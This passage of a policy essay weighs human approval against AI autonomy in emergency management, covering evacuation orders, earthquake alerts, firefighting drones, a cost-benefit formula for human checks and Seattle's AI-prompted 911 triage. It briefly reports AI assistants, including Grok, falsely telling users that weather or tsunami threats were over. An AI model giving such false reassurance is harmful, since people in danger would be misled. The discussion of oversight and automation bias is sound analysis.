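A defender of human command could answer that official backing has to be visible. The Dutch contact-tracing app for COVID-19 was ready before parliament had finished its procedures, and SAPEA reports that citizens took the delay as a sign of weak government support. The app had only a marginal effect. But this example supports the objection as much as the defence, because it suggests that people wanted their institutions to support the technology, not that they wanted an official to make each decision.

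None of these studies tests whether people disobey an order that a lawful authority issues but an AI system chose. Shams lists the effect on public compliance among the questions for future research. Mistakes in an order might matter more than whether a person or an AI system produced it. *To run or not to run*, a 2025 conference abstract, describes an experiment in which 420 people would see a hurricane alert from a human or an AI source, sometimes with the wrong shelter address. The researchers expected AI errors to reduce trust more than human errors, but the abstract gives no results.

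Even a flawless system would fail if residents distrusted it, and they might come to accept a mediocre one. For now, the evidence supports continuing to issue orders in the name of a recognised public body and being open about the use of AI, but it does not show that people will obey only human decisions.

### Someone to answer for the order

The argument from answerability is that when an order harms people, the agency owes them an explanation, and an apology if the order was wrong. The public must also be able to remove whoever was in charge. An AI system holds no post from which it could be removed, so on this argument a person must hold command.

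The duty would remain even if the system never made a mistake. A farmer may lose livestock or a shopkeeper a week's income because of a correct evacuation order, and both can reasonably ask why officials chose their street. There is also a little evidence that people care who speaks after something goes wrong. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* describes a study in which people found crisis statements more credible when a person had written them. However, that study concerned companies, and a resident who has lost a house may want more from a county than a credible statement.

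The Dutch fire staff already expect to answer for what an AI system advises. One said, "If I scale down and it is nevertheless serious, then it's my fault". Another expected public blame for failing to act on information the system had supplied. Shams notes that the literature leaves it unclear whether developers, policymakers or frontline staff are responsible when AI contributes to harm. Philosophers discuss whether anyone deserves the blame in such cases under the name "responsibility gap". That question is separate from who must answer to the public.

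An opponent can accept all of this and still favor letting the AI decide. A fire chief answers for crews without approving each of their actions, and a named official could likewise put an AI system into service and answer for whatever it does.

The comparison works only if the official has similar control over the software. A chief can ask a crew what happened, retrain them or take them off duty. An official who cannot find out why the software left out a street, and has no power to change it, can accept the blame but cannot really answer for the decision. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) makes a similar point about the military. It argues that as autonomy rises, people exercise judgement more in design and policy and less at the moment of action, and responsibility can spread so widely that command starts to fragment. It recommends fixed points at which a person must step in,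 outputs that people can understand and logs that they can audit. The essay is an opinion piece and does not test these remedies.

An identifiable person must therefore be able to inspect, change and withdraw the system, but need not approve every action. Better logs and explanations would make it easier to answer for actions that nobody approved in advance, so AI progress could widen what an official can responsibly delegate, though the official would still have a duty to answer for those actions.

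### Taking over when the system fails

When a disaster cuts the power or the internet connection and an AI system fails, a person has to take over, often at the worst moment. According to the argument from recovery, people who stop making decisions lose the skill to make them, so an agency that wants a commander who can take over has to keep that commander making decisions.

This fits the simulator experiment in which people recovered less well from a failure when the machine had been carrying out the actions. SAPEA's experts cite research suggesting that heavy reliance on language models can erode critical thinking, skill and awareness of the situation. They also warn of "moral deskilling", a decline in people's ability to make hard choices once they routinely delegate them. Much of this literature comes from outside emergency management. A closer example is the pandemic, when staff shortages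 brought in clinicians who lacked the clinical experience that helps them challenge an AI suggestion.

Some participants in the Dutch focus groups also feared that they would forget how to manage without the system, and one asked, "Are you still sharp at the moment the system does something crazy?" Their concern is a reason to measure skill loss, but the tool did not yet exist, so they could only predict its effects.

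An agency could let an AI system make routine decisions and require staff to maintain their skills through regular exercises without it. Agencies already use exercises to prepare for events that few commanders will ever face, and everyday incidents have never given commanders much practice at tasks such as evacuating a city. If the system makes better routine decisions, keeping people in charge merely to maintain their skills means accepting worse ones.

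Exercises take staff time, though, and short staffing is one of the main reasons for buying AI. More reliable systems also make the problem worse in one respect, because rarer failures leave staff with less recent experience of handling them, and the failures that remain may be the most unusual.

One compromise is for people and AI to share the planning. After the 2015 Nepal earthquake, the relief organisation Rescue Global used AI to draft plans and to check whether the plans' assumptions still held. Its responders refined and tested the drafts, and had more time to try alternatives. SAPEA describes this as a success that helped to save lives. Nick Jennings, one of SAPEA's eight experts, had written earlier work that the system drew on, so the account is not entirely independent. The arrangement kept people practised at judging plans but less so at writing one from scratch, which they might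 need to do if the laptops failed.

This argument would be unnecessary if the system never failed, but that would also require a power supply, network and data feeds that never failed, and progress in AI does not guarantee those. The argument justifies regular practice and a manual fallback for a long time to come. It is a weaker reason for people to make every decision while the system is working.

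### Lifting an evacuation order

Suppose a wildfire has kept residents out of a town's eastern zone for two days. An AI system combines satellite heat readings, drone images and the weather forecast, and estimates a 98 per cent chance that the zone will stay safe for the next 24 hours. The incident commander has to decide whether the residents can go home.

When an AI system estimates that it is safe for residents to return after a fire, the commander needs to know which hazards the estimate covers. It may cover only flames, while residents could also encounter fallen power lines, leaking gas or weakened trees. Without the utility company's records, the system has no information about the gas supply, so the lack of a gas warning doesn't show that there is no leak.

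An AI system can give false reassurance when it lacks hazard data. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, replayed 69 cases with active US weather alerts through a preparedness assistant that runs on a Claude language model. Without access to the alerts, the assistant implied in 26 cases (38 per cent) that conditions were calm or that there was no immediate threat. It did so in 31 cases when it was also instructed to disclose that it could not see live alerts, and in none when it was given the alerts. This was a pilot with one model, now an older one, and Fadurudeen both built the assistant and labelled all the responses. None of the alerts was of the highest severity. A more capable model without access to the alerts would have the same gap in its information, although it might be better at disclosing it.

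During the Pacific tsunami alerts of July 2025, the chatbot Grok wrongly told users that the alerts were over, according to Beaty (2025) in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*.

Now suppose that crews have checked the other hazards and the commander accepts the 98 per cent figure. A 2 per cent risk remains. Lifting the order does less expected harm than waiting another day if

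0.02 × H < W

where H is the harm if residents return and the fire does too, and W is the harm of another day away. Put differently, the commander should lift the order if another day away does more than one fiftieth of the harm of a return that goes wrong. The AI can estimate the 2 per cent. Setting H and W means comparing possible deaths with missed medical treatment, lost wages and nights in a shelter, and these fall on different people. A family at the edge of the zone bears more of H, and a dialysis patient in a shelter bears more of W.

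If a forecast could show with certainty that the fire would not return, there would be no risk and no trade-off, though the commander might still have to decide who goes home first if there were too few crews to escort everyone. How far to trust a real forecast depends largely on local conditions. In a dense neighbourhood, where fire-spread models are weak, the 98 per cent could be little better than a guess. Crews walking the streets may find a smouldering attic that the satellite missed, and their reports should reach both the commander and the system. The commander could also write down a judgement before seeing the AI's estimate, to stay practised at making one.

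Obedience matters less for an all-clear than for the original order. Most residents presumably want to go home, and anyone who doubts the all-clear can stay away. Confusion is more likely if an AI tool announces an all-clear while the official order still stands. The Chinese experiments suggest that many people would follow the stricter message, but some might set off for home and meet a police roadblock.

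If a county lifts an evacuation order and a resident returns and dies, the family will ask why the county lifted it. The commander should be able to tell them which hazards the AI system covered, how old its data were and what the crews had found.

An agency could reasonably give the system more freedom to keep an order in force, because a mistake in that direction usually does less harm, though it still does some. When Fadurudeen's assistant had the alerts but only neutral instructions, it raised some alarm in 28 of 32 cases in which no alert was active. Under its normal instructions, which told it not to invent urgency, it did so in none. An agency would need to test for both kinds of error before trusting the system even with this smaller task.

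With today's systems, it seems right that a named official should approve lifting an evacuation order after a check on the ground. This may keep residents away for another hour or two, but a mistaken return would be much worse. The same delay before a first warning could lead to deaths.

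## The case for letting AI act without approval

Supporters of letting AI act without approval start with emergencies in which waiting for a person to approve an action can lead to deaths. They want agencies to require human approval only where it prevents more harm than the delay causes. When nobody can approve an action in time, the alternative to an imperfect AI system is often no action, so supporters do not have to show that the system judges better than a commander.

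### Hazards that outrun a person

Strong shaking from an earthquake can reach a town before anyone has read the alert, let alone confirmed it. Other emergencies allow a few minutes. *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026), a review of 198 studies, cites research in which drones delivered defibrillators two to eight minutes sooner than ground transport. The chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls with every minute, and a two-minute wait for a dispatcher's approval would cancel out the smallest of those gains.

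Approval can also take longer than expected, because a person first has to notice that a decision is needed. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues describe a NASA simulation in which ten certified drone pilots each supervised four drones mapping a wildfire. In one scenario a drone's battery drained too fast, and in another visibility fell across the whole area. Working alone, two of the ten pilots acted on the battery fault and five on the weather. With a software assistant that flagged the risk and recommended a manoeuvre, all ten acted in both scenarios. Measured from the start of the problem, those who acted took 34 to 43 seconds on average with the assistant and 67 to 78 seconds without it.

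The study was exploratory, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in performance. Supporters of autonomy can still point to the eight pilots who missed the battery fault, since a system waiting for their approval would have waited indefinitely. However, the assistant left every decision to the pilot, who usually made it in under a minute. When a hazard allows several minutes, a better prompt may be enough.

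The Eaton Fire only partly supports the argument from speed. After commanders heard that the fire was moving west, it took about 42 minutes to choose the zones and another 25 to relay the list and issue the orders. Automation might have shortened both steps, but shortening the first would also have required better information about the fire than the commanders had.

### Agencies with nobody to ask

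*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) cites Argonne National Laboratory figures showing that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or fewer, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. One full-time employee covers about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. The workload has also grown. Weather and climate disasters costing at least a billion dollars each rose from an average of 3.3 a year in the 1980s to 23 a year from 2020 to 2024, partly because more people now live in high-risk places.

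If the emergency manager must approve every warning and a flood gauge passes a dangerous level at three in the morning, the agency may have to wake the only person who can give approval. That person may be ill or already out at the river. On this view, a formal requirement for human approval protects nobody if the agency cannot staff it.

These figures cover only the offices that plan and coordinate, and fire crews and dispatch centres may not be as short of people. Tiny offices are also the least able to test an AI system, set sensible limits on it or notice when it starts to go wrong. Instead of letting AI act without approval, they could share a duty officer with neighbouring counties or have a state agency approve warnings overnight. Staff shortages are therefore the strongest argument for autonomy when a larger body has already tested the system and set its limits.

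Emergency managers do not seem to be asking for AI to have much autonomy. Greenberg and Anderson drew on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations, who identified 40 uses for AI. The most pressing uses were in planning and situational awareness, and emergency managers were particularly hopeful that AI could take over administrative work. Spending less time on grant paperwork would give an office more time to approve warnings. The managers also worried about losing oversight and weakening human judgement.

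### When the link to the commander fails

A system can lose contact with its operator when a disaster brings down phone masts or when a drone flies behind a ridge. If the system needs approval for every action, it must then stop its task. That may be right for a drone filming a fire, which can fly home, but it would make little sense for one carrying a defibrillator 30 seconds from the patient.

Designers have to choose in advance whether a machine that loses contact will return, land, wait or carry on. Whichever they choose, nobody approves the action when it happens, so an agency that flies drones has already accepted some autonomy. The agency can decide which action suits which task.

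A machine that loses contact with its commander may also lose information it needs to act safely. In a wildfire, for example, it may not know that helicopters and air tankers are flying low through smoke nearby. Dulchinos and colleagues note that aviation accidents were a joint leading cause of death among US wildland firefighters in 2022, and that the national body coordinating wildfire standards still classes small drones as an airspace hazard. Letting a machine that is out of contact finish a delivery in clear airspace, which a person has already authorised, is easier to defend than letting it start a new water drop.

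Most AI products on the emergency market need a continuous internet connection, so many could not use this freedom. The argument applies almost only to software that runs on the drone, the siren or the local computer.

### Automatic actions that emergency services already accept

A common type of fire sprinkler releases water without anyone's approval. Heat expands the liquid in a small glass bulb until the bulb bursts and the water flows, while sprinklers in cooler parts of the building stay shut. A building owner who insisted on approving each release would seem reckless. Industrial plants also shut valves and stop machinery automatically. Liu and colleagues describe how nuclear and chemical plants adopted predefined rules because such rules are consistent and easy to audit, though they adapt poorly to new circumstances.

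Japan's Earthquake Early Warning system acts on a larger scale. An earthquake sends out weaker waves at roughly 6 kilometres a second and more destructive ones at roughly 3.5. Seismometers near the source detect the faster waves, and software estimates the earthquake's location and size and forecasts how hard each area will shake. If the forecast passes a set threshold, the system sends an alert. According to Liu and colleagues, this takes seconds.

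Suppose the nearest seismometer is 15 kilometres from an earthquake's source. The first waves reach it in 2.5 seconds, and the software might need another five to calculate and send the alert. The destructive waves take about 29 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres away, so its residents get roughly 21 seconds of warning. A town 25 kilometres away gets none, because the shaking arrives after about seven seconds, just before the alert is sent. If a duty officer spent 20 seconds confirming each alert, the city would get only about one second of warning.

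Machines can use the seconds of warning before an earthquake's shaking arrives better than most people can. Japan's bullet trains brake automatically when seismometers detect a large earthquake. A train at full speed needs more than a minute to stop, so it has often only slowed down when the shaking arrives, but a slower train is less likely to derail. Some Californian fire stations have doors that open automatically on an alert, before the shaking can jam them and trap the engines inside.

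The Japanese system does make mistakes. On 5 January 2018, two modest earthquakes struck opposite sides of the country at almost the same time. The software treated them as one larger earthquake, and phones around Tokyo sounded an alarm for strong shaking that never came. The false alarm frightened people, but they then went back to what they were doing.

Such systems are acceptable partly because they follow fixed rules rather than learning from data, so engineers could trace the 2018 error to a particular step and change it. However, Liu and colleagues describe an earthquake warning system that uses machine learning to combine satellite positioning with seismic data and improve accuracy. It would be odd to reject a better detector only because it learns from data.

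The range of actions a system can take seems to matter more than whether it uses machine learning. An earthquake alert can stop a train or open a door, and a needless stop delays passengers by a few minutes. Engineers can replay years of recorded earthquakes to see how often the software would have been wrong. A learned detector connected to the same brakes could pass the same test. A planning agent that may close roads, move crews or evacuate streets is much harder to test, because it can make many more kinds of mistake, some of them lethal. Liu and colleagues found that few systems in operation learn in real time, and that critical decisions generally remain under human oversight.

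### Firefighting drones in Alaska

Several companies want drones to put out forest fires automatically, roughly as sprinklers do in a building. In June 2026, three teams tested autonomous systems near Nenana, Alaska, in the final of a competition run by XPRIZE, a non-profit that offers large cash prizes for solving difficult problems. According to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026), each system had to watch a vast area for eight hours, then detect, locate and suppress up to three small controlled fires without human intervention.

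Mouallem, who attended the trials, reports in *How to win an XPRIZE* that the systems had ten minutes to find and extinguish each fire, which could be anywhere within 1,000 square kilometres. They also had to leave decoy barbecues and campfires alone. Volunteers from the University of Alaska stood nearby to put out any fires the systems missed.

The teams divided the job in similar ways but detected fires differently. The German company Dryad Networks used solar-powered ground sensors that pick up gases from smouldering material before flames appear. One drone then checks the spot with an infrared camera, and a second drops water. AURA Foresight mounted cameras on boom lifts to look for smoke, and used software to coordinate off-the-shelf drones carrying balloon-based payloads. Anduril, an American defence company, combined a heat-sensing tower with patrolling aircraft. Its software sends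 the nearest suppression drone, which confirms the fire's position on the way and drops balls of retardant.

Early detection matters because, as XPRIZE explains, a drone can put out a fire in its first minutes but not an established one. A two-minute wait for approval would have used a fifth of the ten minutes allowed.

Anduril failed to detect either of its first two fires and chose to try a third. EcoPortal's *Durante una prueba, sistemas con drones autónomos vigilaron casi 400 millas cuadradas* (2026) reports that all three teams eventually passed the detection stage and two began attacking a fire, but none put one out within the limit. No team won the grand prize, which XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation* puts at $3.5 million. XPRIZE (2026) still awarded $4.55 million across the wildfire competition, including $2.2 million to Anduril, $1 million of it for detection.

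Teams found it hard even to get a system to the site. Mouallem reports that 29 teams qualified for this part of the competition, 13 systems were tested in the semi-finals, and XPRIZE named five finalists in January. Several finalists then withdrew, including a team whose original suppressant capsule had failed to win approval from the US aviation regulator. AURA Foresight joined late, after a place opened up.

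These results are encouraging for detection but poor for suppression. They don't show how much time autonomy saved, because no team flew the same mission with a person confirming each target. Skipping approval would not have helped Anduril find the two fires it missed. The site was remote and nearly empty, so a drone that attacked the wrong target, such as a barbecue, would usually have done little harm. The drones might not have been able to fly over a suburb in winds like those that grounded every aircraft at the Eaton Fire.

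### When a human check is worth the wait

The argument so far depends on how much harm a check prevents and how much it causes. An agency can compare the two if it puts rough numbers on them. The harm values below share one scale and are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a proposed action is wrong | 0.1 |
| c | Harm of a wrong action | 20, then 100 |
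| q | Share of wrong actions that the check catches | 0.5 |
| h | Harm per minute of delay | 0.5 |
| t | Minutes the check takes | 2 |
| r | Share of right actions that the checker wrongly refuses | 0.02 |
| H | Harm of refusing a right action | 50 |

A check prevents harm when the proposed action is wrong and the person catches it, which is worth p·q·c on average. It causes harm when the action is right. The delay then costs h·t, and the risk of a mistaken refusal costs r·H. Since the action is right with probability 1 − p, the check is worth having when

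p·q·c > (1 − p)(h·t + r·H)

Suppose software spots smoke on a camera and proposes sending a fire engine, and one proposal in ten is a false alarm. The right-hand side is 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.02 × 50), or 1.8. If the station has several engines, a wasted trip does little harm, say 20. The check then prevents harm of 0.1 × 0.5 × 20, or 1.0, which is less than 1.8, so the software should send the engine at once.

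If the engine is the last one in the district, a wasted trip leaves everyone else without cover. When the harm from a wrong action, c, rises to 100, the check prevents 5.0 units of harm, so a dispatcher should confirm the fire first, even though the software and its error rate are the same in both cases. Confirming becomes worthwhile once a wrong action does more than 36 units of harm. The fire department could turn that threshold into an operating limit by letting the software send any engine except the last without approval.

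Whether a faster check would help depends on how many engines are available. With several available, a dispatcher would have to decide within about 13 seconds for the check to be worthwhile, and even the assisted pilots in the NASA simulation took longer than that to respond. With only one engine left, the check would be worth a delay of up to about nine minutes.

Software can often act first and let a person reverse the decision. For example, it could send a fire engine immediately while a dispatcher checks the camera and recalls the engine if necessary. This human-on-the-loop arrangement avoids most of the delay and still catches some of the errors. It is less useful for a water drop or an evacuation message, which nobody can take back.

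### What the calculation leaves out

An agency rarely knows p. The example with several engines assumes that one proposal in ten is wrong, but a check becomes worthwhile if more than one in six is. Smoke from an unfamiliar source, such as a burning battery plant, could easily push the error rate past that point without anyone noticing. The calculation is therefore least reliable in the unusual disasters that most worry defenders of human command.

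Errors can also be correlated, since a dispatcher who looks at the same misleading camera image as the software will tend to make the same mistake. Suppose the dispatcher catches only a tenth of the errors instead of half. Even with the last engine at stake, the check then prevents 1.0 units of harm but still causes 1.8. (Half is only a convenient figure, and experiments are needed to find out how many errors people catch in practice.) The formula only compares acting with a check and acting without one, so this result doesn't show that the software should act alone. With these numbers, the agency might do better to find a second source of information or stop using the software for that task.

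Mistakes can also repeat across incidents. A faulty software update could send every engine in the county to false alarms on the same afternoon, whereas a careless dispatcher sends one engine to the wrong place. Adding up the average harm of each action may understate the total, because having ten engines away at once may do far more than ten times the harm of having one away. Capping the number of actions the system may take in an hour would help, whatever the average error rate.

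The formula also adds together harms that fall on different people. Delay hurts the family in the burning house, and a wasted trip hurts someone across town whose fire engine comes late. Weighing one against the other is a value judgement. An agency may be tempted to count the harms unevenly, because a wrong automatic action leaves a log entry and an identifiable victim, whereas people may blame a death from delay on the fire. This could make agencies too cautious about autonomy, although failing to use an available system might also expose them to a legal claim in some circumstances.

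### Estimating the error rate from a simulation

Before an AI system has a record in the field, an agency has to estimate p from tests. The experiment by Dcruz and colleagues, in which an AI system outperformed people at five linked decisions about disaster posts and images, shows how much an agency can learn from such tests. A right answer earned one point and moved the system to the next decision, a wrong answer lost five points and ended the scenario, and a request for more data lost one point.

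The researchers ran the system through 1,809 scenarios. They asked 61 people, only 12 of them stakeholders in rescue or relief operations, to complete at least two scenarios each in a web application. The AI was right 88 per cent of the time and the people 63 per cent. The paper's 39 per cent advantage is this gap of 25 percentage points measured relative to the human score. Picking the option that the underlying classifiers scored highest was right 82 per cent of the time, so most of the advantage over people came from the classifiers. The people worked without those scores, so the experiment did not measure how they would have done with AI advice.

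Putting 88 per cent accuracy directly into the formula gives a p of 0.12. However, this average hides some of the errors that would matter most. The classifier for humanitarian needs scored only 0.49 out of 1 on posts about affected people, using a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Another classifier found only 47 per cent of the destroyed buildings in drone images. An agency that used the average would underestimate the risk of overlooking the people in greatest need.

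Errors also build up over a sequence of decisions. If each decision is right 88 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all five decisions in a scenario are right only about 53 per cent of the time. The paper reports a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of the 1,809 scenarios (96 per cent), but this is inconsistent with the average score of 1.4 it also reports. Even if every other scenario had received the lowest score of −5, the average would be 4.6.

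By the end of training, the AI never asked for more data, while the people did so about 10 per cent of the time. This may have had more to do with the scoring than with good judgement. A system that is right 88 per cent of the time gains 0.28 points on average by answering immediately, whereas asking loses it one point. If the penalty for a wrong answer had been 50 points, as it perhaps should be for overlooking a trapped family, asking would have been far more attractive. The researchers' choice of penalties thus partly played the role of c in the formula.

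The decisions in the experiment were only labels, so no crews were sent and no residents could be misled. The experiment supports letting AI sort incoming reports without approval, provided that staff can still see the ones it sets aside. It offers little support for letting AI dispatch a rescue team. Dcruz and colleagues call for checks on ethical and legal compliance, and for safety mechanisms around irreversible decisions, before practical use.

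An agency could better estimate a system's error rate by running it alongside staff without letting it act, then comparing what it would have done with what turned out to be right. After 30 trials without an error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as one in ten, and it takes about 300 error-free trials to bring that down to one in a hundred. A busy dispatch centre might collect 300 cases in a day or two, but a county that orders a large evacuation once in ten years will never collect that many.

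## Whether a human who approves an AI's advice is in control

The calculation of when a human check is worth the delay assumed that the checker catches half of the wrong actions. Much policy rests on a stronger assumption, that a person with the final say controls the outcome. In September 2026, Seattle's fire chief told the city council that dispatchers, not software, decide what happens to a 911 call. Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that councilmember Rob Saka welcomed this, calling it "really important to make sure humans remain in the loop". The European Union's requirement of human oversight for high-risk AI is based on a similar idea.

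A person can have the authority to make the final decision and still lack the practical control to stop a mistake or the knowledge to recognise one.

### What a person needs in order to refuse

An approval step makes a difference only if the person rejects bad advice. To do that, they need time, independent information, competence, the power to refuse and freedom from any penalty for refusing.

The person approving the advice needs enough time to look at the evidence as well as the recommendation. They also need information that did not come from the system they are checking, such as what a dispatcher hears directly from the caller. A dispatcher who reads only the software's summary of the call has almost no independent information. The person must also be competent at the task and know the mistakes the system usually makes. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking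 and Dispatch Operations*, a scoping review, dispatch decisions still depend on the dispatcher's experience when callers give ambiguous or insufficient information.

A commander who can only accept or reject an AI system's complete plan needs an alternative to be able to refuse it, because rejecting it may otherwise leave the crews with no plan. An agency can also penalize refusal informally, by asking for a written reason for every refusal but not for approvals, or by judging dispatchers on how quickly they finish calls. Even where the employer is neutral, staff may expect the public to blame them if they ignore a warning that turns out to be right, a concern raised by one of the Dutch fire service employees.

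Doing well on one condition does not make up for failing another. Twenty years of experience are of little use to a dispatcher who has three seconds to decide. The conditions are necessary for control but probably not sufficient, because someone who meets all five can still accept bad advice out of habit.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have a broader account of control, which does not require anyone to approve individual actions. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons and tries to define it. The paper starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. Applied to a machine and the people around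 it, the theory gives two conditions for control.

The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. If a caller's chest pain is a reason to send an ambulance quickly, the system's output should change when a caller reports chest pain, but not because of something irrelevant, such as an accent. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that they are morally responsible for its effects.

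A fire sprinkler can meet both conditions without anyone approving each release of water. It responds to heat, which is nearly always the right reason to release water, and an engineer who understood it chose where to install it. If a dispatcher approves every AI recommendation without understanding the software, that approval alone meets neither condition.

An agency can use the practical conditions to check fairly directly whether the person at the last step can stop a mistake. The tracking and tracing conditions also cover the managers who bought the system and the engineers who built it, but they are harder to test, partly because people's reasons conflict. For example, a fire chief has good reason to keep ambulances free, while a caller has good reason to want one. The account does not settle which reason the system should track when it can't track both.

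### Seattle's nurse-line prompts

In February 2022, the Seattle Fire Department began transferring some 911 callers with minor problems to a nurse line in Texas run by American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, or order an Uber or an ambulance. The fire chief, Harold Scoggins, expected dispatchers to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year (Seattle Fire Department, 2022). The department also changed AMR's contract so that ambulances ordered by the nurses no longer had to meet its time standards, and it stopped tracking how long those callers waited.

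The AI came later, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), a Seattle Times investigation. In 2019, the department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti, a Danish company whose software analyses emergency calls. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, said the department at first used the AI only to check completed calls, for example to see whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. Live prompts began in December 2023. The software now processes every medical 911 call, and if a call seems suitable for the nurse line, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen. Scoggins told the council that the message depends on the caller's words, pace and tone.

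The dispatcher then decides whether to transfer the call, so a human is in the loop. The department has described prompts to divert a caller but none that warn against it. If the software has no such warnings, it can't correct a dispatcher who transfers too many people.

No publicly available data show how often dispatchers follow the prompts. The best indirect evidence is the number of callers transferred to the nurse line. In a 2024 Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50 per cent increase in transfers. A department spokesperson later corrected this to 32 per cent, and Corti added that the increase was in line with the department's protocols. AMR counted about 7,400 transfers in 2024, according to Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance*. If the 32 per cent increase was from 2023 to 2024, there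 were about 1,800 more transfers in 2024.

This suggests that the prompts changed what happened to many callers, even though dispatchers made every decision. It does not show that the dispatchers deferred too much, because the prompts may have corrected a tendency to send ambulances to people who did not need them. Sayre had also hoped that dispatchers would start using the nurse line at similar rates, but their rates still differed. They seem to have kept some independence, although a caller's treatment may still depend on who answers.

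The Seattle Fire Department did not notify callers about the software, explain it on its website, or put it through the review that Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires for some technologies. The department's *2023 annual report* mentions "an AI component to our dispatch system to route calls for service more quickly", and Corti advertised its work in the city, but few callers would have learned from either that software was helping to decide whether they got an ambulance.

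The department had also received a warning about bias based on accents, disabilities and race. In a 2019 memo, a technology officer in the city government recommended ways to reduce the risk, including a plan to share details with the public, but the recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere", according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). FireRescue1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026) reports that experts now want the city to suspend the AI until it completes a public evaluation.

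### The wrongful death suit

The case most often linked to the software is that of Pamela Hogan, 71. Beekman's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* gives the timeline. On 8 April 2022, Hogan called 911 with severe knee pain, and a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She told the nurse that she was trapped in bed and could not eat, drink or reach the bathroom. The nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours. Hogan called 911 four more times that evening, and dispatchers told her to keep waiting. When the ambulance came, more than 10 hours after her first call, she was no longer answering her phone, and the crew left without her. Her body was not found in the apartment for six weeks.

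Hogan's estate sued the city and AMR in 2025, blaming the wait for her death. The estate's medical experts argued that lying immobile had probably made her heart problems worse. The city and AMR called this speculative. Phone records showed a few outgoing calls about two days after she called 911, which suggests she was still alive then. There was no autopsy, and the medical examiner's office gave probable heart disease as the cause of death.

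Judge David Keenan refused to dismiss the case because the parties still disputed the facts. He later found that the city owed Hogan a duty of care, and declined to rule out that it was responsible for what its contractor did. He did not decide whether the delay caused her death, and the case ended before a jury could do so at the trial planned for September 2026. The estate dropped its claim against the city and, a few hours later, settled with AMR on confidential terms.

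The suit was about the nurse line and the ambulance wait. According to the department, live prompts began 20 months after Hogan's call, so the AI had no part in her transfer. Corti's chief executive has written that AI gave Seattle dispatchers "real-time" support from 2019, which contradicts Lombard's account, but no reported allegation attributes the transfer to software. Even so, an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* repeats the mistake, claiming that the use of the AI contributed to "at least one wrongful death lawsuit".

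Hogan's case is still relevant to the prompts because the same rules apply to callers dispatchers transfer today. A wrong prompt could lead a dispatcher to transfer someone into a system with no limit on how long they wait.

### Who controls what in Seattle

The dispatchers meet several of the conditions for control. They hear the caller themselves, which gives them independent information. They can refuse, and Lombard told Beekman that the department does not penalise them for ignoring a prompt. It is less clear how much time they have.

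Competence is the weak point, through no fault of the dispatchers. People learn which advice to distrust by finding out when it was wrong, but the city does not follow callers after a transfer, so a dispatcher who follows a bad prompt may never learn that it was bad. Scoggins told the council that these callers "are now out of our system", which KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) describes as a gap in oversight that he acknowledged.

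The department's managers have the same problem on a larger scale. In 2025, Sayre told a symposium that they had "validated that this AI system can work" and should next use it for more serious calls. In May 2026, the department had no measurements to share showing whether the AI improved outcomes for callers. The University of Washington is now evaluating the programme. Until it reports, it is hard to name anyone in the department who understands the system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. No one outside the department knows whether the prompts treat callers with strong accents differently, which is a question about tracking. Dispatchers therefore seem to have reasonable control over each transfer, while the city has rather little control over the programme.

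### How often people catch a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. All the radiologists could see the scans for themselves and reject the suggestions, yet even the most experienced made errors on more than half of the scans with a wrong suggestion.

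Time also affects whether people reject an AI's wrong advice. Domfeh and Dancy describe experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants disagreed with wrong AI predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. The task was to predict how students would perform, which is very different from managing an emergency, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

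They do show a problem with treating every second of checking as a loss. In the example of a fire station with several engines, the dispatcher caught half of the errors however long the check took, and a check longer than about 13 seconds did more harm than good. With Rastogi's figures instead, a 10-second check causes slightly more harm (0.98 units) than it prevents (0.96), but a 25-second check prevents more (1.34) than it causes (1.09). An agency that shortens its checks to save time could still delay its response while gaining very little protection against errors.

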